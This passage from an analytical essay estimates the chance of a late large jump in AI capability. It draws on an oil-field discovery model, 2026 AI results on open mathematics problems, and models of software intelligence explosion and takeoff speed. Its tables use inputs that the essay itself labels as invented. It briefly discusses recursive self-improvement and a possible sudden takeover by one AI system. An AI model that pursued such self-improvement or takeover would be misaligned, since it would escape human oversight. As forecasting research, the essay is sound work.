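Researchers could also test an idea in small experiments and then apply it in a much larger training run. If its gain grew with computation as the Transformer's does, a run with 1,000 times the computation would multiply the gain by about 15, so a twofold improvement in the experiment would become about a 30-fold improvement in the full run. Laboratories can better predict this increase by testing at several intermediate sizes, as long as the trend is regular enough to extrapolate.

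### Mathematics as a test of a new searcher

Events in mathematics in 2026 are the closest thing to an experiment on what happens when a new kind of searcher starts on an old pool of problems. Mathematicians had worked on many famous problems for decades, and on some for over a century, before AI systems became good enough to attempt them.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a year was four. One of the 2026 results was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic obtained on 20 November while working with internal Claude models.

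An older estimate suggests that mathematicians used to settle conjectures far more slowly. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) used conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found that notable ones had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that about half were still open a century after they were proposed. At that rate, mathematicians would settle about one in 290 every six months and take about 56 years to settle 32 of 100. AI Impacts warns that its data are probably biased, since people remember some conjectures because they stayed open so long, but the acceleration would still be enormous even if the estimate were far off.

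Mathematicians had written these problems down before AI systems solved them, so nobody could later assign a surprising success to a separate pool, as they could with most late oil finds. But a list of open problems is an unusual sample, because important theorems that were easy to prove never stayed on it for long. It shows that large finds can remain undiscovered after a long search, but not what share of all large finds did.

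### Faster search or a new play

A new search method can speed up the discovery of oil fields that were already within reach, or it can bring new fields within reach, as it did beneath the salt off Brazil. The difference matters for AI because searching a depleted pool of ideas faster yields ever smaller finds, while opening a new pool can yield large ones.

Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which released papers on 372 open problems on 6 October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so about one in 11 led to a published result. Of the 372 results, 63% were full solutions and 27% covered special cases. A typical result took about three hours of computation, which they estimate very roughly to have cost $100 to $1,000.

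Some of these results do not look like work that mathematicians were about to complete. One concerned the zeta function, a formula whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the relevant zeros lie on a single line, where a quantity called the real part equals 1/2. Before October, mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver near the edge of the possible region. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, which rules out a quarter of the region. The mathematician Tim Santens, who commented in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought of this result as "complete science fiction". If the model had only sped up the existing search, we would expect it to have solved mainly problems that experts thought were nearly within reach.

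On the other hand, the AI results were not limited to one accessible kind of problem. Computers have long been good at searching for counterexamples, which are single cases that disprove a general claim, but these made up only 21% of OpenAI's results. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the AI systems were apparently doing much the same mixture of work as people.

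Tao, a mathematician who has closely followed the use of AI in the subject, sees no clear border between the problems that AI can solve and those it can't (Tao 2026). Tao attributes this partly to how quickly the systems change and partly to companies not disclosing their failures. Geologists can at least argue about the boundaries of an oil play, whereas the apple-picking model assumes that the robot's reach ends at a definite height. OpenAI's zeta result casts some doubt on such a sharp limit, because it did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computation. If so, a problem that looked out of reach with a small amount of computation came within reach with more.

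A second attempt at the unsolved problems could help show whether AI is searching the same pool faster or has opened a new play. If the same system kept solving problems as OpenAI used more computation, faster search would be a good description. If it soon stopped, and its successor then solved many at once, a new play would fit better. Several new models appeared during the six months that djbinder examined, so the totals mix both effects. My judgment here would be hard to defend, but the combination of long-standing giants and a sudden cluster of finds looks more like a new play than a faster search of an old one.

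### Proofs that lead to other proofs

The mathematical results also support the idea that discoveries refill the pool. The paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which is close to Weitzman's crossing of two varieties. Roman Sauer, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, recognised one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he considered as far apart as possible. The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. It had been available for years, but nobody had used it successfully on those problems.

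Some results in the release depend on others. One paper uses two new theorems from the same release to prove a result about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can determine which equations have solutions in fractions. Four of the other papers cite the zeta result. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects this to continue, and thinks that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could use them to do many new things.

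Tao nevertheless describes good open problems as a non-renewable resource that AI systems are now mining. There are infinitely many possible problems, such as calculating a very distant digit of pi, but hardly any would teach mathematicians anything. Tao compares this to a country surrounded by ocean that runs short of drinking water.

Aaronson and Tao could both be right, because they are describing different stocks. Each proof adds to the stock of techniques, while each solved problem reduces the stock of worthwhile targets until somebody thinks of another. Tao also worries about the incentive to share problems, since even a rumour that someone is working on one can now prompt a large AI effort to solve it. Mathematicians may start keeping their best questions private, and the pool of public problems could then shrink even though the subject has more to offer than before.

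For AI research, the stock of techniques matters more than the stock of questions, because researchers can keep asking the same question, such as how to train a better model with less computation. Tao's point still applies to the possible answers, since an unlimited supply of untested combinations is no use if almost all of them are worthless.

### Why prominence is a poor measure of size

Mentions in papers are a less uniform measure than barrels of oil. Old problems have had more time to be mentioned, and problems in large research fields have more people to mention them. Papers also mention a conjecture when they assume it is true, so the Riemann hypothesis gained mentions from the many theorems that depended on it. This last kind of mention reflects importance, while the others mostly reflect age and popularity.

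ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) tries to measure importance more directly. Language models compared pairs of problems from a list of 1,273, and a statistical model turned their judgments into a ranking. The criteria included how central a problem is to its own field and how far a solution would reach into others. They also included fame, so the ranking shares some of the weakness of counting mentions. ProofAtlas warns that the order of neighbouring problems can be uncertain. It also sometimes ranks a problem and an important part of it separately, so a single proof could count as several large finds.

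A result can also be important to mathematicians while barely improving efficiency. Aaronson mentions a new algorithm for the Fourier transform, a very common calculation that breaks a signal into frequencies. For n data points, the standard method takes a number of steps proportional to n log n. The new one reduces the power of the logarithm from 1 to 0.9999999999999. Ignoring overheads, that would save about one step in three trillion on a billion data points. It's a striking theoretical advance, but Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use it in practice soon, and it would be too small to see on a creaming curve that measures gains in compute efficiency.

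A count of solved problems can therefore show that a new searcher finds things earlier searchers missed, but it can't be converted into doublings of efficiency.

### Listed problems and unknown ideas

Open problems are also easier targets than undiscovered ideas because somebody has already identified them. According to *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026), a person now often needs only to pick a problem that a respected mathematician has published, give it to a leading AI model with some encouragement, and wait an hour or two. Anderson calls an open-problem list "a bullseye painted on your field". The equivalent in oil exploration is a map of promising structures that haven't been drilled yet.

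The list also shows searchers which problems are largest, so they can direct their effort towards those. OpenAI's results covered 90 of ProofAtlas's top 500 problems. If all 500 were among the 4,000 that OpenAI posed, the model produced results on 18% of them, compared with about 8% of the rest. Famous problems come with more published groundwork, and OpenAI may have spent more computation on them or been keener to publish the results, but they are unlikely to be easier in themselves. Nobody has a similar list of undiscovered training methods, ranked by how much computation they would save.

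Epoch AI's rediscovery test came closer to a search for unknown ideas. Its models had the clear goal of finding a better post-training method, but no statement of what to prove or build, and they achieved little. The test took place in the same autumn as OpenAI's mathematical release but used different systems. Tao thinks that even in mathematics, identifying a promising problem has become the scarce resource.

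The time and money needed to check ideas widen the gap. A computer can verify a formal proof, and 42% of OpenAI's results came with one that covered the whole argument. A promising training method has to be tested with experiments, which are sometimes expensive. An AI system that thought of ideas a hundred times faster than people would not speed up the search a hundredfold if most of the time were spent waiting for training runs. New search methods could still open the equivalent of a new play in AI research, but the speed of experiments would limit how fast researchers could explore it.

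## Estimating the chance of a late large jump in AI

A late large jump could come from an idea researchers have missed within their present approach, or from an approach nobody has tried yet. The oil model covers only missed ideas, so an overall estimate needs a separate figure for new approaches.

### Combining the two parts

Let p be the chance that researchers find a large idea within the known approach over the next T years. Suppose that new approaches open at an average rate of n a year, and that each has a chance q of yielding a large idea at once. If all these events are independent, new approaches yield an average of nqT large ideas over the period, and the chance that they yield none is e^(−nqT). The chance of at least one late large jump is then

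1 − (1 − p)·e^(−nqT)

The following inputs are invented, and serve only to show how the calculation works:

| Invented input | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of a large idea from the known approach (p) | 2% |
| New approaches per year (n) | 0.2 |
| Chance that a new approach yields a large idea at once (q) | 30% |
| Years (T) | 5 |

On average, one new approach opens in the five years and brings 0.3 large ideas. The total chance of at least one large idea is 1 − 0.98·e^(−0.3), or about 27%.

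If the known approach has no large ideas left (p = 0), the total is still 26%. Refining the creaming estimate could therefore change the total by only about one percentage point.

The creaming estimate matters more if the discoverability exponent β is low. Suppose the known approach is a gamma pool with a = 1, researchers have found half of its ideas, and it originally held one idea ten times the mean size. Over the next five years they do as much searching as they have done so far. If the large idea had a chance u of escaping the search to date, the chance that it escaped and now turns up is u(1 − u). With the same invented figures for new approaches, this gives:

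| Exponent β | Chance from the known approach | Total chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0 | 26% |
| 0.5 | about 6% | 30% |
| 0.25 | about 19% | 40% |
| 0 | 25% | 44% |

It also matters if new approaches are rare. If one opens every fifty years instead of every five, the total in the original example falls to 5%, and the known approach accounts for about two fifths of that.

The estimate depends more on the rate of new approaches, for which there is little evidence. An analyst who counts the Transformer in 2017 and large-scale training on written reasoning in 2024 gets two in ten years, or 0.2 a year. But two events are statistically compatible with any average rate from about 0.02 to 0.7 a year, which puts the total chance of a late large jump anywhere from about 5% to 67%. Starting the count in the year of a famous success also makes the rate look too high.

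Using a single average rate slightly overstates the total. If the rate is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4 a year, the average is still 0.2, but the total falls from 27% to 24%.

### Effort and calendar time

A creaming curve plots discoveries against search effort rather than time, so it can't show how soon a discovery will come. If AI systems automate much of AI research, search effort could accumulate very quickly, and progress could be fast even if each find is small.

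In an invented example, researchers have found half of a pool of 1,000 ideas with a = 1 and β = 1. Repeating all the searching done so far would take them ten years at the present pace, but automated researchers would take one year.

| | One year at the present pace | One year at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas found | 24 | 167 |
| Share of the pool's total gain | 2.3% | 13.9% |
| Average next find at the end of the year, compared with the start | 95% | 67% |

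The automated year brings six times as much progress, although the average find shrinks by a third. Because efficiency gains multiply, the difference in performance is far greater than sixfold. If the average idea in the original pool was worth a tenth of a doubling in efficiency, or a gain of about 7%, the ordinary year improves efficiency 5-fold and the automated year about 15,000-fold. A rival laboratory might reasonably call that a jump, even though no single discovery was large.

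Automation could also open new approaches sooner. If they arrive ten times as often as in the original example, the five years bring an average of three large ideas, and the total chance rises to about 95%. This is because the five years contain fifty years' worth of searching, even though large ideas are no more common per unit of research.

That figure assumes that automated researchers are as good at opening new approaches as at improving old ones. Cunningham and Shetty point out that the usual models of AI-assisted research imply a lasting acceleration, while their apple-picking model produces bursts. If AI systems pick only the ideas within easy reach and leave new approaches to people, the large gains from the known approach run out sooner and the total stays near 27%.

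### Eth and Davidson's model

The most detailed argument that progress could accelerate without large ideas is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson. They consider what happens once AI systems can do all the work of AI research, if the amount of hardware stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who then improve the software further. But improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If the feedback outweighs this difficulty, progress keeps getting faster, and the result is a software intelligence explosion.

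Their simplest example starts with one AI researcher that writes a paper a month. After two months and two papers, software efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the pair need three months, and progress is slowing. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. In general, progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last, and slows down if it takes more.

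Eth and Davidson express this as r, the number of times software doubles each time the cumulative amount of research doubles. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month, the model gives:

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long | more than 8-fold |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | more than 30-fold |
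| 1 | the same | about 4,000-fold |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | unlimited after 5.6 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | unlimited after 3.4 months |

Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software nears the physical limits of the hardware, but they see no reason for those limits to lie just above human ability. Even in the top two rows of the table, a great deal happens within a year.

The best-supported estimate of r comes from image recognition, where Epoch AI found a central value of 1.4 and a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson allow for improvements that these figures leave out, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because these AI researchers would lack the growing computing power that past researchers had for their experiments. The final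 range includes the threshold, so progress may or may not accelerate. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up by Davidson and Houlden, puts the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of fitting in more than ten years at about 20%.

Steady returns of this kind don't fit every finite pool. If r is constant, a tenfold increase in total research effort cuts productivity to a tenth. In the gamma pool with a = 1 and β = 1, productivity eventually falls with the cube of total effort, so the same increase cuts it to a thousandth. This means r must drop below 1 and any explosion must end. A constant r does fit a pool with β = 1 in which the number of ideas larger than x is proportional to 1/x, up to some maximum size. Researchers still find the largest ideas in that pool early, and later progress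 comes from large numbers of ever smaller ones. An intelligence explosion is therefore compatible with strong creaming. Eth and Davidson say that their analysis does not depend on discontinuous jumps.

### The limit on experiments

The main objection is that AI researchers need experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computing power. Adding more researchers to the same chips may achieve little. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), in which Davidson replies to the objection, states it with a standard formula from economics:

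speed of progress = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is computing power and L is the amount of research labour, both set to 1 at the start. The number ρ describes how well one can replace the other. When ρ is negative, extra labour is worth less and less, and progress can never exceed a maximum speed:

| ρ | Speed with 100 times the labour | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
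| −0.2 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0 | 10 | no limit |

Epoch AI raised the objection using a ρ of −0.4, taken from American manufacturing. Davidson thinks AI research is more flexible, with ρ most likely between −0.2 and 0. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Very able researchers could also design better tests and stop unpromising ones early. And the economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, so they are a weak basis for predicting the effect of a millionfold increase.

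A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that more efficient algorithms don't increase their number. Davidson's reply is the most persuasive part of the case. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the number of such experiments that supply could support has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithms kept improving. Davidson still gives only a 10 to 40% chance that software progress could match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training computation within a year on fixed hardware.

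Direct evidence is inconclusive. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two versions of this kind of formula to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. One version found that labour could readily replace computing power. The other, which accounted for the growing size of leading models, found that the two were complements, so a shortage of computing power would hold back progress. Newer theoretical work hasn't resolved this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves the limit on experiments out of its model, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds possible shortages of human labour and of computing power for training and running the models.

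If hardware is fixed, ideas that help only in very large training runs could also go unnoticed. Forethought describes growth in computing power as unlocking new pools of ideas. In the first version of the figures from Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, but only 155 times as efficient for training runs held at 10^18 operations. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 7 months overall, but about every 13 months for the runs of fixed size. A similar correction to the image-recognition estimate would cut r from 1.4 to about 0.7, below the threshold. But if an explosion began after a further large expansion of hardware, there might be many newly unlocked ideas to work through.

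In the two-part example, a large jump would still be likely even if experiments were tightly limited. With ρ at −0.4, research could go at most 5.7 times as fast. If new approaches sped up by that factor instead of ten, the total chance of a large jump would be 82% rather than 95%.

### From a large idea to a jump in capability

These totals are the chances of finding a large idea, not of a sudden jump in what AI systems can do. Lundin discovered the Johan Sverdrup field in 2010, but it produced no oil until 2019. A large AI idea also has to be tested, scaled and adopted, so its effect may be spread over years.

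The effect can be converted into years of ordinary progress, as AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* does for other technologies. If efficiency doubles every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the Transformer's 6.3 doublings at the scale of 2017 equal about four years of progress. AI Impacts makes its strongest claims of rarity about discontinuities of more than ten years. An idea would need a gain of about 33,000-fold to reach ten years, so even the largest idea on record falls well short. The gap would be wider if the trend also included growth in computing power.

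The same idea could cause a sudden jump or a gradual speed-up, depending on how quickly developers put it to use. Suppose a discovery is worth five doublings. If a laboratory uses all of it in its next model, that model arrives more than three years ahead of trend. If the industry takes three years to make the idea work at full scale, progress runs at a little over twice its usual rate during that time, with no visible jump.

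Training also delays the benefit of any discovery. Eth and Davidson note that the main training phase of a leading model can last several months, and they expect developers to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten it. A 30-fold gain, for example, could make training three times as fast and leave a tenfold gain for building a more powerful model. They think long training runs would probably postpone an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

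Adoption is usually gradual because a new product replaces something slightly worse. AI Impacts gives the example of an audio player, which developers can copy to millions of machines almost for free. This changes little because each machine already had a player that worked nearly as well. Easy copying can amplify an existing jump in quality, but it doesn't create one.

Capability could also jump without a large idea if a small improvement let AI systems take over the last research task that still needed people. A list of discoveries ranked by size would not distinguish this improvement from other small ones.

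### What each side needs to assume

People who expect continuous progress often argue from how large ideas tend to be, but seldom from whether the large ones run out. The economist Robin Hanson thinks a sudden local takeover by one AI system is unlikely because innovation is rarely so "lumpy" (Hanson 2019, *How Lumpy AI Services?*). His evidence, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, is that most innovation consists of many small advances and an occasional bigger one, and that no academic field looks especially lumpy when measured by paper citations.

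Hanson's argument assumes that large ideas contribute little of the total at any stage of the search. The creaming model assumes nearly the opposite, that a few large finds hold most of the volume and explorers have already made them. The language model record fits Hanson's premise badly, since two ideas supplied 88% of the doublings that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Their measurement leaves out data and post-training, where progress may have been more even. Hanson could also use the creaming model to argue that we have already found the large ideas, but that would count against a late jump only within the known approach.

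Christiano (2018), an AI alignment researcher, relies on a different premise in *Takeoff speeds*. He argues that someone will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI before anyone builds the real thing, because the worse version is easier to build. That version would already transform the world, so the final step would not come as a shock. This argument allows for large ideas, as long as they are useful when half-developed and people are looking for them. The Transformer is a fair example, since its advantage was modest in small models and grew with computation. The argument fails if an idea does almost nothing until it is complete.

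Continuity in this sense is limited reassurance, because continuous progress can still be fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous from one millimetre to the next but dangerously steep to ski down. It reports an earlier forecast by Davidson of about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Such a forecast depends on feedback and investment, and doesn't require any future idea to be large.

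Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a sharp discontinuity from an approach that doesn't yet exist. Byrnes believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that today's language models lack, and cites the human brain as proof that it is possible. Once a new approach built on this core does anything impressive, Byrnes expects it to reach superintelligence within zero to two years, after only 0 to 30 person-years of further research. The discovery would take effect almost immediately, because training would take perhaps a couple of weeks on very little hardware and developers might never release an intermediate version.

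In the two-part estimate, Byrnes sets q close to 1. This value doesn't depend on the exponent for language models or on recursive self-improvement, which Byrnes thinks would only shorten an already short transition. Older scenarios of sudden takeoff, which Byrnes associates with Eliezer Yudkowsky, put more weight on AI systems improving themselves. A high q doesn't imply that the jump is close. In 2025 Byrnes guessed that human-level AI was probably 5 to 25 years away, which suggests a fairly low rate of arrival over any five-year period.

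The obvious objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable and simple idea. Byrnes concedes that such breakthroughs are rare but lists a few, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He adds that many mathematical proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover.

AI Impacts is unconvinced that intelligence has a single simple key. People have invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities are rare, with only about five verified cases of more than ten years' progress at once. It would find the argument compelling if there were strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple for an invention, and if very simple inventions caused discontinuities more often than its survey suggests. That survey is a reasonable starting point for estimating q, but it covers technologies in general and provides little evidence about how often AI researchers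 will open a new approach.

Christiano and Byrnes could both accept everything the oil model implies about language models and still disagree about whether the first working version of a new approach would stay weak long enough for other people to notice it and catch up.
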